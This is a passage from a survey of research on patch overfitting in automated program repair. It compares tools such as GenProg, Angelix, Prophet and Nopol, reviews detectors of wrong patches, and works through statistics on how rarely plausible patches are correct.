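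The students overfitted too, and their final submissions often failed KLEE tests. The difference between their results and the tools' was not statistically significant, although the students' results varied more. In an earlier technical report based on 956 of the bugs, Smith and colleagues had written that novices overfitted more than the tools when both had the instructor's tests, but they did not repeat that claim in the published version. Students could read the assignment but saw only how many tests they passed, while the tools could run every test but had no other information about the task.

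### Synthesis-based repair overfits as well

GenProg and RSRepair generate patches more or less at random, so a system that reasons about the code might do better. *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) tested this on Angelix, a leading synthesis-based system for C. Angelix derives constraints from the tests and solves them, much as Nopol does, and tries to keep the new expressions close to the original code. The study also covered SemFix, an older system, and two variants of Angelix that use other synthesis engines, CVC4 and Enumerative.

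Le and colleagues used 225 IntroClass programs and about 650 bugs from Codeflaws, a collection of entries to online programming contests. Codeflaws also has two test suites per program, because contestants can see some of the tests and the organisers keep the rest hidden. The researchers counted a patch as overfitting if it failed any held-out test.

| System | Overfitting patches, IntroClass | Overfitting patches, Codeflaws |
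|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

One faulty median program shows how the constraints can be too weak. From a single test with the input (6, 2, 8), Angelix inferred that two conditions in the code must both be false. It found a patch that met this constraint but gave the wrong answer for (8, 2, 6). After the researchers enlarged the test sample to include (8, 2, 6), Angelix inferred that the second condition must be true for that input, and its new patch passed every held-out test.

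Across the whole sample, more tests helped less than this example suggests. Le and colleagues concluded that test suite size had little effect on how often synthesis overfits. That fits the IntroClass results, where Angelix's overfitting rate was 84% with a quarter of the tests and 75% with all of them. It fits Codeflaws less well, where the rate fell from 88% to 54%. The visible suites in Codeflaws have only three tests on average, so a quarter of a suite is about one test.

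The source of the tests also mattered less for Angelix, which overfitted in 73% of cases with the KLEE tests and 75% with the instructor's. The other two engines overfitted in about 95% of cases with the KLEE tests and about 80% with the instructor's.

### Real bugs in Java projects

Homework and contest entries are much smaller than the software people use at work. To study larger programs, researchers usually use Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Earlier researchers had tried repair tools on 224 of its bugs, found patches for 9.8% to 15.6%, and judged the patches by reading them. Yu and colleagues combined reading with generated tests and found that 40 of Nopol's 42 plausible patches were wrong.

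*Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues, 2022) applied the two-suite method to 357 bugs from five Defects4J projects totaling about 300,000 lines of code. It tested Java versions of GenProg and RSRepair, along with Par and SimFix, which learn from human fixes. Par applies 12 templates based on common developer edits. SimFix adapts similar code from elsewhere in the project, guided by patterns in past fixes.

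Each bug came with the developers' tests, which guided the repair. The researchers generated a second suite with EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, taking the output of the developers' fixed version as correct. They ran EvoSuite ten times per bug for 30 minutes each, merged the results and wrote some tests by hand. They kept a bug only if the new suite ran every statement in the methods the developers had changed and at least 80% of the statements in the surrounding classes. Between them, the repair tools had patched 106 of the 357 bugs, and 71 of these met the standard. The median suite for those 71 had 648 tests.

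| System | Bugs patched, of 357 | Patches that pass every held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 49 | 24.3% |
| Par | 38 | 13.8% |
| SimFix | 68 | 46.1% |
| RSRepair | 44 | 19.5% |

The average patch passed about 96% of the held-out tests, compared with roughly 70% in the homework study. But the unpatched programs already passed 98.3%, because a bug in a large project affects only a small part of what the project does. Motwani and colleagues therefore compared the program before and after applying the best patch that each tool had found for each bug. Of these 137 patches, 65% brought no improvement and 28% made the program fail more tests. SimFix did best, improving the program for 46% of the bugs it patched.

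As in the earlier work, the developers' own tests usually led to better patches than generated tests did, and combining several patches did not help. Larger test suites still gave better patches, but the effect was now tiny. For GenProg, each additional test was associated with a rise of 0.02 percentage points in held-out tests passed. Higher coverage, meaning the share of the code that the tests run, was associated with slightly worse patches for three of the four tools. Smith and colleagues had used the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage, so they could not have seen that the two were related differently to patch quality.

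The share of patches that pass every held-out test can differ from the share that are correct. Generated tests can miss wrong patches, as they did in the study by Yu and colleagues. Tests can also reject correct patches. Motwani and colleagues judged patches against the developers' version, and a correct patch might behave differently from that version on inputs for which the developers didn't intend any particular behavior. Researchers still disagree about how best to label patches.

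### Formal specifications and a higher rate of correct patches

A formal specification states in logic what a program must do for every input, including those no test covers. An automated verification tool can then try to prove that the code meets the specification. In *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*, Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021) built a set of Java programs that such a tool had verified against their specifications, and made variants with exactly one bug each. They ran seven well-known repair systems on the variants, using ordinary test suites, and checked the patches against the specifications.

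About 59% of the patches were correct, well above the share for any system in the other studies. Easier programs seem a more likely explanation than lenient judging, because a proof is harder to satisfy than a finite set of tests. Each program had a single bug, whereas a student's program may have several, and a program that someone can specify completely is probably simpler than a typical open-source project. The result shows that overfitting is not inevitable when tests guide the repair. Nilizadeh and colleagues still found that the tools definitely overfitted, since about four patches in ten were wrong.

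### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Study | Programs | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Student programs in C | KLEE tests | Median patch passes 75% of tests |
| Le and colleagues | Student and contest programs in C | Second test suite | 13% to 46% of patches pass every test |
| Motwani and colleagues | Open-source projects in Java | Tests generated from the developers' fix | 14% to 46% of patches pass every test |
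| Nilizadeh and colleagues | Specified Java programs with one bug each | Verification tool | About 59% of patches correct |

The first result is a percentage of tests and the others are percentages of patches, and these can differ greatly. In the Defects4J study, GenProg's average patch passed 96% of the held-out tests, but only 24% of its patches passed them all.

The second and third ranges are almost the same by coincidence. They come from different tools, languages and kinds of program, and the tests used to check the patches also differ. Contest organisers write tests to catch wrong entries, while EvoSuite generates them to run as much code as possible.

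Even within a single study, the results depend heavily on the sample. SemFix overfitted more often than Angelix with CVC4 on the homework programs (87% against 80%), but less often on the contest programs (68% against 84%). A tool's overfitting rate also covers only the bugs for which it finds a patch, so a tool that patches only easy bugs can have a lower rate than one that attempts harder ones.

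Percentages can also change their meaning when one paper quotes another. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) gives overfitting rates of 73% to 81% for the study by Le and colleagues and 92% to 98% for the three systems in the MIT group's audit. The figures for the Le study match a plain average of the four systems on each benchmark, which doesn't show that individual rates ranged from 54% to 87%. For the audit, counting only plausible patches gives 89% to 95%, so the quoted figures must include patches that failed the tests or use some other total.

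### How many patches a developer has to read

In *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024) asked how much trouble wrong patches cause in practice. They ran ten repair tools on Defects4J under the same conditions and counted the different plausible patches each tool produced for each bug. After three hours, 155 bugs had at least one patch, and the median number of patches per tool and bug was two, so a developer would usually need to read only two patches to find a correct one or learn that there was none. Petke and colleagues concluded that overfitting might be less of a problem than researchers had thought.

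They also proposed a simple standard for judging any tool that claims to filter out wrong patches: it should save more work than picking patches at random. If K of N patches are correct and a developer reads n of them, the probability of seeing at least one correct patch is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two patches, one of them correct, reading one gives a 50% chance and reading both gives certainty. With seven patches, one of them correct, the developer has to read six for a chance above 85%. The second case matters because the mean count was 6.71, far above the median, so for some bugs the tools produced a great many patches. The calculation also assumes that the developer recognises a correct patch on sight.

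This median measures the reviewer's workload, not the share of patches that are correct. If a tool produces two patches for every bug and all of them are wrong, the median is still 2, so the finding is compatible with the high overfitting rates in the other studies. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026), which has several of the same authors, still describes overfitting patches as more common than correct ones.

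In *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless cited the 2024 study as a reason to score patches by tests alone. They had about 195,000 patches from 13 language models, far too many to read. They also cited Ouyang and colleagues, who had found that passing the tests correlates strongly with being correct. That correlation is the better reason, and it may justify using test results to rank models, but it does not show that most of the passing patches are correct.

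Campos and colleagues report that the models fixed 542 of 712 bugs. They count a bug as fixed if at least one of a model's 15 candidate patches passes the tests. Each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong patch to pass, and nobody read the patches that passed, so 542 is the number of bugs with a plausible patch, not necessarily a correct one.

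## 2015 to 2021: changing the search so that fewer wrong patches come out

Once researchers knew how often patches overfit, they changed how repair systems search for patches. They ranked candidates so that likely fixes came first, banned edits that were usually wrong, preferred small changes, and added tests during the search. The biggest gain in correct patches came from combining a richer set of edits with better ranking. The other changes mostly removed wrong patches.

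### A richer set of edits, tried in a better order

SPR and its successor Prophet, both built by Long and Rinard, can make edits that GenProg cannot. Their standard versions look at the 200 most suspicious statements in a C program and have six kinds of edit:

- tighten or loosen an `if` condition by joining a new condition to it with "and" or "or";
- put a new `if` around a statement;
- insert a `return`, `break` or jump that runs only under a new condition;
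- insert a statement that initialises memory;
- replace a variable, function or constant in a statement with another;
- copy an existing statement to a new place and replace a value in it.

Testing every possible condition would take too long, so both systems start with a placeholder condition and check whether any sequence of true and false results from it would make the tests pass. If they find one, they look for a real condition that produces it. In the standard versions, a new condition checks whether a variable is equal or unequal to a value it had in a failing test.

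SPR and Prophet try patches in different orders. SPR follows fixed rules, beginning with patches that change only a branch condition. Prophet learns its order from developers' past fixes. It describes each patch by a list of features, such as how the old code used the values that appear in the new code, and gives each feature a weight. The weighted sum of a patch's features determines its probability, and training sets the weights to make the developers' fixes as probable as possible.

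SPR and Prophet share a search space that contains a correct patch for 19 of the 69 real defects in GenProg's benchmark. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 defects with SPR and 15 with Prophet. GenProg and RSRepair each correctly fixed one defect, while AE and the deletion-only system Kali each fixed two.

### Why a larger search space can give fewer correct repairs

Long and Rinard tested still richer search spaces by varying the number of statements from 100 to 2,000 and adding two extensions. One allowed new conditions to use "less than" and "greater than" and to compare two variables. The other allowed a replacement value to be a short expression, such as a sum. Across all 16 combinations, only 24 of the 69 defects had a correct patch in the space, and no defect had more than four correct patches. They then ran both systems on those 24 defects for up to 12 hours each.

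| Number of defects | SPR, standard | SPR, largest space | Prophet, standard | Prophet, largest space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch exists in the space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| First plausible patch is correct | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passes first | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| Time runs out first | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The last three rows divide up the defects in the first. The largest space contained correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet found correct patches for nine fewer. Part of the reason is the time needed to work through many more candidates. Outside php, the average space grew from about 46,000 patch templates to 574,000. A larger space also has more wrong patches that pass the tests, and a system that stops at the first patch that passes may never reach the correct one.

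The withdrawal program shows the second problem on a small scale. The standard version of SPR can tighten the guard to `amount >= balance and P`, where P compares a variable with 100, its value in the failing test. Two such patches pass both tests, one with `balance != 100` as P and the other with `amount != 100`, but both are wrong. The extended conditions also allow `amount > balance`, which is correct, but they add five wrong choices that pass both tests: `balance < 100`, `balance > 100`, `amount < 100`, `amount > 100` and `amount < balance`. The system produces a correct patch only if it tries one before any of the seven wrong ones.

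In real programs, a plausible patch is much less likely to be correct. In the time allowed, the standard version of Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for the programs other than php, and 7 of them were correct. For php, it found 285, and 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's test suite, which has about ten times as many tests as any of the others.

Good ranking matters most when the tests are weak. A developer who read up to ten plausible patches for each defect would find a correct one for 5 defects outside php using Prophet's ranking, compared with an average of 2.1 with the same patches in random order. For php the figures are 11 and 10.4, because its tests have already removed most of the wrong patches.

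Ranking cannot help when the search space contains no correct patch. This was the case for 45 of the 69 defects in every configuration, and a system may still return a wrong patch for them. Long and Rinard conclude that repair systems need information beyond the tests, and suggest smaller search spaces aimed at particular kinds of error. They point to ClearView, which learns conditions that hold in a program's normal runs and enforces them when an attack breaks one. It stopped nine of ten attacks on Firefox and needed at most three candidate patches for each. ClearView works only on a few kinds of fault, such as writing outside the allowed memory, so most of its candidates are at least relevant.

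### Forbidding edits that are usually wrong

Another way to use information beyond the tests is to write down what a bad patch looks like. In *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), Tan, Yoshida and colleagues read the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for GenProg's benchmark. Even with SPR's richer edits, 28 of its 40 patches were wrong. The researchers looked for features that the wrong patches shared and correct patches almost never had, and turned them into seven rules. A repair tool may not:

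1. delete a `return`, an exit, an assertion or a call to an error function;
2. delete an `if`, a `switch` or a loop;
3. delete the only statement in a block;
4. delete an assignment to a variable that a later `if` checks;
5. delete the statement that updates a loop's counter;
6. insert a `return` or jump anywhere except at the end of a block;
7. add a condition that is always true or always false.

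In the withdrawal program, rule 2 blocks patch A, which deletes the guard. Rule 3 blocks GenProg from deleting the "refuse" line, because it is the only statement in its block. Rule 6 blocks patch B, because its special case returns 0 before the guard runs. However, no rule blocks the wrong condition `amount >= balance and balance != 100`. The rules are better at blocking crude edits than wrong conditions that happen to fit the tests.

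GenProg's original patch for a bug in findutils, a set of file-search tools, removed the only `return` statement from a function unrelated to the bug. Rule 1 blocked that deletion, and the search instead found a patch in the function that was crashing. This patch deleted the statement that caused the crash, whereas the developers had moved a neighbouring line. The new patch was still wrong, but it would have led a developer to the right part of the code.

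Tan and colleagues tested the rules on 86 bugs. They ran GenProg (using AE's search method) and SPR with and without the rules, and compared the best patch for each bug. With the rules, GenProg's wrong patches fell from 73 to 70 and its correct ones from 3 to 2. SPR's wrong patches fell from 59 to 57 and its correct ones rose from 12 to 13. The location of the patches improved more. When the rules changed GenProg's patch, the new patch edited the same line as the developers' fix 15 times, compared with once for the old patch. When the rules left the patch unchanged, they still made the search about 1.4 times as fast for GenProg and 1.7 times as fast for SPR.

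The rules did remove many wrong patches when a tool returned several for the same bug. For 49 bugs that had played no part in writing the rules, SPR's total fell from 87 patches to 54, and all 33 missing patches were wrong. But neither tool repaired any of these 49 bugs correctly, with or without the rules. (The researchers counted a patch as correct only if it was nearly identical to the developers' fix, so they may have missed some.)

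GenProg lost one of its three correct repairs because the right fix for a php defect was to delete an `if` statement, which rule 2 forbids, so it returned a wrong patch instead. Banning all deletions worked less well than the seven rules, partly because GenProg could still insert an early `return` to skip the code it would have deleted.

The rules also work for Java. When added to jGenProg2, a Java version of GenProg, they cut the number of plausible patches for 14 bugs from 67 to 29 and the average repair time by 22.6%. Those figures do not show how many correct patches remained.

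### Preferring the smallest change

A repair system can also rank the candidate patches and look for the highest-ranked one that passes the tests. Mechtaev, Gao and colleagues (2017) describe this as the usual response to overfitting. Prophet bases its ranking on past fixes. Other systems rank smaller changes higher, on the theory that a program with one bug is mostly right and a good patch should leave most of it alone.

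DirectFix (2015) minimises changes to the program's text. It gives a solver hard constraints, which require the program to pass the tests, and soft constraints, each of which keeps one part of the original code unchanged. The solver meets all the hard constraints and as many of the soft ones as it can. Angelix (2016), from the same group, also prefers expressions close to the original. To handle larger programs, it first works out which values the suspicious expressions would need for the tests to pass, and then searches only for expressions that produce those values.

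Qlose (2016), by Loris D'Antoni, Roopsha Samanta and Rishabh Singh, measures how much a patch changes the program's behaviour on the tests as well as how much it changes the code. The two measures can differ because a very small edit can change what a program does on many inputs.

For the withdrawal program, ranking patches by how much text they change gives a different order from ranking them by how much behaviour they change. Across the million pairs of balances and amounts from 1 to 1,000, patch A changes the result for 500,500 pairs, patch B for one, and patch C, the correct patch, for 1,000. Patch B therefore changes behaviour least, but it fixes only one of the 1,000 wrong results. It also changes more text than patch C, because it adds a special case while patch C changes one operator. A measure that counts both text and behaviour could favour patch C over the other two.

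Even so, a tool has only the tests, not the behaviour on all million pairs, and the tests may not distinguish two small edits. Replacing `>=` with `>` is one change to the guard, and so is replacing `amount` with 0, which gives `0 >= balance`. Both versions pass both tests with the same results, but the second allows any customer with money in the account to overdraw.

The smallest change is also wrong when the right fix is large. A missing feature or a fault spread over several functions may need dozens of new lines, but a search that prefers small patches favours disabling one check if that is enough to pass the tests.

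Angelix's record suggests that these problems are common. *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* (Zemín, Godio and colleagues, 2025) ran Angelix on the IntroClass homework programs. It checked the patches against formal specifications with Pex, a tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its specification. Of 89 patched programs, 23 were correct. All 7 patches were correct for an assignment that converts scores to letter grades, but only 1 of 33 was correct for an assignment that finds the smallest of four numbers.

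Held-out tests can make Angelix look better than it is. Zemín and colleagues also checked Angelix patches that Le and colleagues had published with their earlier study. Of 422 distinct patches that passed the instructor's tests, only 80 passed the check with Pex. The researchers could not match these patches to particular experiments, so the result is not an error rate for Angelix in normal use. It does show that a suite of 13 to 18 tests can miss many wrong patches, even for programs of about 30 lines.

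### Adding tests during the search

A repair system could generate more tests as it works to catch wrong patches that weak tests let through, but it would need to know what output each new test should expect. UnsatGuided, which Yu and colleagues built around Nopol, takes the expected outputs from the unpatched program and tries to discard the wrong ones.

1. Run Nopol on the developers' tests to get a first patch.
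2. Use EvoSuite to generate tests for the files that the patch changes, recording the unpatched program's output as the expected answer.
3. Add one of these tests and run Nopol again, with twice the time it needed for the first patch.
4. If Nopol finds a patch, keep both the test and the new patch. If it finds none, drop the test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining test.

In step 4, the method drops a generated test if Nopol cannot satisfy both that test and the developers' failing test. This can happen when the generated test requires the buggy behaviour to stay, because the failing test requires it to change.

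In the withdrawal program, a test recorded from the input (50, 50) expects the buggy refusal, so patch C fails it. If Nopol can't find another condition that fits all the tests, UnsatGuided drops the new test and patch C survives. But if Nopol can use the constant 100, `balance < 100` fits this test and the two original ones, so UnsatGuided would keep the bad test and replace patch C with a wrong patch. Such mistakes are more likely when Nopol has more conditions to choose from, because it can then satisfy more combinations of tests.

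On the Defects4J bugs, UnsatGuided reduced regressions in 16 of the 19 cases where Nopol's patch had introduced them. It did little for incomplete fixes, improving two and making two worse, as Wu and colleagues note in their audit. Yu and colleagues argue that any method that takes its expected outputs from the buggy program will have this weakness, because those outputs are wrong for the inputs that still need fixing. UnsatGuided did not break any patches that were already correct, and it led Nopol to some new correct ones. It was slow because it runs Nopol once for each generated test. For two bugs, a single batch generally took more than 13 hours.

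*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) describes Opad, a tool that checks patches without needing expected outputs. Opad generates inputs and rejects a patch if the patched program crashes or misuses memory. In the paper's evaluation, it rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches. Adding it to SPR raised the number of correctly repaired bugs from 11 to 12.

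Rejecting a wrong patch helps only if the search can then find a correct one. If Opad removed the same share of the wrong patches that Prophet found outside php, more than 600 would remain alongside the 7 correct ones. Opad also misses any fault that does not crash the program or misuse memory, such as the balance of −30 that Patch A returns. Yang and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the generated tests could improve repair further if they had better oracles. The crash check can also reject a correct patch that lets the program run far enough to reach an older, unrelated bug.

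Wu and colleagues distinguish between using new tests to filter finished patches and using them to guide a new search. Filtering can only shorten the list of patches. A new search may find different patches, but each candidate takes longer to check, so the system may run out of time before it finds a correct one.

Zemín and colleagues measured this trade-off on the homework programs. They added about 100 or 1,000 tests to each instructor's suite, taking the expected answers from a correct program, and gave the tools two hours per run. The table shows how many of the programs with a plausible patch had a correct one, and how many programs the tool ran out of time on.

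| Tool | Original tests | About 100 more | About 1,000 more | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nopol | 6 of 32 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Angelix | 23 of 89 | 33 of 36 | 16 of 20 | 5, 47, 69 |
| GenProg | 30 of 127 | 10 of 256 | 11 of 193 | 2, 135, 237 |

For Nopol, the extra tests removed 24 of 26 wrong patches and left the number of correct ones unchanged. Nopol discards tests it classifies as redundant, so the larger suites did not make it run out of time. With 100 more tests, Angelix produced ten more correct repairs and almost no wrong ones. With 1,000 more, it still produced few wrong repairs, but it ran out of time more often and produced fewer correct repairs than with the original suite.

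GenProg's results are harder to explain because it patched twice as many programs with 100 extra tests, although any patch that passes the larger suite would also pass the smaller one. Zemín and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of its search, but chance alone seems unlikely to double the total. The extra failing tests may also have helped guide the search, since a candidate patch could now score higher by passing some of them. In an earlier version of the study, *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, the time limit was one hour, and GenProg ran out of time on every program with either of the larger suites.

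## 2017 to 2026: telling overfitting patches from correct ones

Even the improved searches returned many wrong patches, so researchers also built detectors to judge finished patches. Some detectors use the reference patch, which suits a researcher grading a repair system on old bugs. An open bug has no reference patch, so a detector for everyday use must work from the buggy program, its tests and the patch itself. These detectors have turned out to be much less reliable than those that use the reference patch.

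### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same inputs to find where they behave differently. DiffTGen, which Qi Xin and Steven Reiss published in 2017, checks patches this way. It uses EvoSuite to generate tests to find an input on which the patched program and the developers' version give different outputs. In the withdrawal program, the input (100, 130) would expose patch A, because the developers' version refuses the withdrawal and patch A returns −30.

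DiffTGen found tests that exposed 39 of 79 candidate patches as wrong. Wu and colleagues caution that the 79 were patches that might be wrong, not ones already shown to be. The other 40 therefore remain undecided.

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* evaluates a broader version of the idea, called random testing with ground truth. This method generates tests from the developers' fixed version, as Yu and colleagues and Motwani and colleagues did, and labels a patch overfitting if it fails any of them. The study ran each of two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, 30 times per bug and discarded tests that did not pass consistently on the fixed version.

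The study ran about 4.5 million tests on 638 patches from 14 repair systems. A patch fails a test if it produces the wrong output, raises an unexpected error, doesn't raise an expected one, or takes too long to run. The researchers behind those systems had already labelled 381 of the patches overfitting and 257 correct. The tests exposed 274 of the 381 overfitting patches, or 72%.

DiffTGen exposed 143 of the same 381. One reason is that it compares only output values, so it misses patches that make the program crash when it should return a result. It also had less time for each search (60 seconds against 100). Wu and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the comparison how much each difference mattered.

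Some wrong patches fail on so few inputs that random testing can miss them. Of the million pairs of balances and amounts from 1 to 1,000, Patch A is wrong on about half, so ten random inputs would almost certainly expose it. Patch B is wrong on 999, so even 1,000 random inputs would have only a 63% chance of including one of those. Random testing is therefore better at finding a broad regression than a fix that is almost correct.

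The tests also failed on 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of these labels were wrong, and the researchers who had assigned them agreed in every case. The other six failures were false alarms. In three of them, the developers' own fix contained an optimisation or an imperfection that a correct patch need not copy. False alarms also arise because test generators have no information about which inputs are valid. If the bank's developers had happened to refuse negative amounts, patch C would fail a generated test with the input (100, -20), even if no customer could enter a negative amount.

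Generating the tests took over 87% of the total time. Researchers can save most of that time by reusing existing tests. A set from an earlier project exposed 219 of the 381 overfitting patches on its own. PatchDiff, a later tool, compares coding agents' patches with developers' fixes in a similar way.

### Who decides whether a patch is correct

The ten mistaken labels were spread across 6 of the 14 repair systems. Of the 257 patches labelled correct, 160 matched the developers' fix except for formatting and comments, so labelling them took no judgement. All ten mistakes were among the other 97, an error rate of about one in ten. The people who build a repair system usually label its patches too, which gives them a reason to be generous.

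Reviewers can also mistake a correct patch for an overfitting one. Three repair systems produced the same patch for Chart-3, a bug in a Java charting library. One team called it correct, another called it overfitting, and the third could not tell. A panel of outside developers judged it overfitting. After an email exchange, two of the original teams agreed that the patch was correct.

That panel was part of a larger study, *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2019), which asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches. Five of them judged each patch, and all five agreed on 118, or 62%. Wu and colleagues report that the majority view matched the original label for most groups of patches. The reviewers had not worked on the projects, so their agreement suggests that they read the code consistently, but not that they knew what its developers intended.

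Researchers score every detector against these labels. When a detector's result differs from the label, the label is sometimes wrong, and detectors trained on labelled patches also learn the labelling errors.

### Comparing how the program runs before and after a patch

PATCH-SIM (Xiong and colleagues, 2018) identifies overfitting patches without a reference patch. It assumes that a correct patch changes how failing tests run but leaves passing tests running much as before. It also generates new test inputs to supplement the developers' tests. These inputs come without correct outputs, so PATCH-SIM infers whether each new test passes or fails by assuming that tests that run through the program in a similar way probably have the same result.

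1. Generate new test inputs with Randoop.
2. Run each one on the unpatched program and record its trace, the sequence of steps it takes through the code. If the trace is closer to those of the failing tests, treat the new test as failing. Otherwise treat it as passing.
3. Run all the tests again on the patched program and measure how far each trace has changed.
4. Reject the patch if the passing tests change too much, or change more than the failing ones.

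In the withdrawal program, the input (50, 50) follows the same path as the failing test, where the guard is true and the program refuses. PATCH-SIM would therefore classify this input as failing, which means a patch should change the program's behaviour on it. Patch B doesn't, and that counts against the patch. A test recorded from the unpatched program would have missed patch B's failure here. But PATCH-SIM can also mislead, because (100, 130) follows the same path and the program is right to refuse it. PATCH-SIM would classify this input as failing too, so the overdraft that patch A allows would count in that patch's favour.

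In the original evaluation, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. It also rejected 16 of 194 fixes written by developers (8%). When a later team tested it on such fixes, it did much worse, rejecting 65 of 175 (37%).

Rejections like these happen because a correct patch sometimes has to change how passing tests run. One correct patch to the Apache Commons Math library made the same edit as patch C, replacing `>=` with `>` in a guard that raises an error. Some passing tests triggered the error before the patch but not after it, so PATCH-SIM rejected the patch.

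### Learning from labelled patches

Other detectors learn from examples. ODS extracts features from each patch's code without running the program. Its developers count 202 features, including whether a changed variable is local and whether the patch moves code. ODS then trains a set of decision trees on thousands of patches labelled correct or overfitting.

A second approach uses a language model to produce the description. The model turns code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a classifier learns to use those numbers to separate correct patches from wrong ones. Embeddings can be sensitive to superficial details, so renaming a variable can change the classifier's prediction even though the program still does the same thing.

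Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this weakness with *ComPass*. They used 18 rules that rewrite code without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming local variables or turning one kind of loop into another. They trained the model on about 1.2 million rewritten snippets so that versions of the same code would have similar embeddings and different code would not. They then trained a classifier on 2,274 labelled patches from more than 30 repair tools, along with rewritten copies. ComPass classified 88.35% of the patches correctly, about six percentage points more than the best earlier system of this type.

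A third approach is to ask a language model directly whether a patch is correct. LLM4PatchCorrect does this with StarCoder, a code model with about seven billion parameters. Williams and colleagues tested it on 798 patches from ten older repair tools. It rejected 87% of the wrong patches but kept only 45% of the correct ones. On 169 patches written by a language model, it rejected 77% of the wrong ones and kept 37% of the correct ones.

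Invalidator, a detector that executes the patched program, had the opposite fault. It kept 92% of the correct patches from older tools but caught only 35% of the wrong ones. It took about three minutes per patch, compared with eight seconds for the language model. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of detector but did not test this.

### A test on 1,988 patches, of which 83 were correct

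Most of these detectors first showed good results on collections of patches that made them look better than they were. Many repair tools stop at the first patch that passes the tests, and some discard unpromising candidates using rules tuned to a well-known benchmark. Collections built from their output therefore leave out many of the wrong patches that a more thorough search would find. Some researchers also added developers' fixes because correct patches were scarce.

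Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, built a harder collection of patches. (This is a different group from the one that made Opad, the crash checker.) They ran PraPR, a repair tool fast enough to try every edit in its search space, on 796 bugs from Defects4J, and it found 1,988 plausible patches. At least two people compared each patch with the developers' fix, and they judged 83 correct and 1,905 overfitting. For one bug, PraPR found 39 plausible patches, compared with 7 from 21 other tools combined.

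The team then tested nine detection methods, most of which did worse than before. The table shows how five of them did on the PraPR patches and on an earlier collection of 902 patches, 248 of them correct. Opad appears twice because the team ran it with two test generators. The ODS figures for PraPR cover only patches for the older Defects4J bugs. PATCH-SIM could run on only some of those patches, including just ten correct ones.

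| Detector | Wrong patches rejected, earlier set | Correct patches kept, earlier set | Wrong patches rejected, PraPR | Correct patches kept, PraPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapGen (similarity to the old code) | 78% | 42% | 96% | 6% |
| Anti-patterns (forbidden edits) | 33% | 85% | 19% | 66% |
| Opad with EvoSuite tests | 14% | 100% | 14% | 98% |
| Opad with Randoop tests | 10% | 100% | 18% | 82% |
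| PATCH-SIM | 39% | 78% | 43% | 70% |
| ODS | 95% | 73% | 82% | 30% |

CapGen and two similar methods are based on the assumption that a correct patch stays close to the original code. Each labels a fixed number of the most similar patches correct, in this case 83. Each found four or five of the 83 correct patches, compared with the three or four expected from random choice. In this collection, the wrong patches were closer to the buggy code than the developers' fixes were.

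Textual similarity can also be a poor measure of similarity in behaviour. Replacing an `if` condition with `false` has the same effect as deleting the whole block, since the block never runs, but one measure gave the first edit a similarity of 0.83 and the second 0.34. Kali, the deletion-only system, relies on this kind of edit, so a detector based on textual similarity could accept a patch that removes a feature because the patch is short.

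ODS failed for a related reason. Most PraPR patches make one small change to a single line, such as replacing a method with another of the same type, so most of the features that ODS measures stay the same. ODS also rejected more than 40% of the developers' own fixes.

Opad held up best, mainly because it looks only for crashes and errors. For the same reason, it let through more than 80% of the wrong patches on both collections.

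One newer method ranked patches better. It uses a language model to measure how natural the patched code is, meaning how well the model predicts it. Bugs with both correct and wrong patches had 9.6 patches on average, and this method put the first correct one at position 4.1. A random order would put it at about 5.3 or earlier. The three similarity methods did worse than random order, putting it between 6.3 and 7.2.

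### How rare correct patches undermine an accurate detector

Even a detector that had kept its accuracy would have done poorly on the PraPR patches, because so few of them were correct. A detector that rejects 90% of wrong patches and accepts 90% of correct ones would accept about 75 of the 83 correct patches, but also about 190 of the 1,905 wrong ones. Only 28% of the patches it accepted would be correct.

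In general, let π be the share of patches that are correct, k the share of correct patches that the detector keeps, and d the share of wrong patches that it catches. The share of accepted patches that are correct is

πk / (πk + (1 − π)(1 − d))

With k and d both at 90%, the result depends heavily on π.

| Collection | Correct patches | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Half correct, half wrong | 50% | 90% |
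| Earlier collection of 902 patches | 27% | 77% |
| Ten older repair tools (Williams and colleagues) | 16% | 63% |
| PraPR | 4% | 28% |

A detector that kept 90% of the correct PraPR patches would have to reject all but 8 of the 1,905 wrong ones (99.6%) for 90% of the patches it accepted to be correct.

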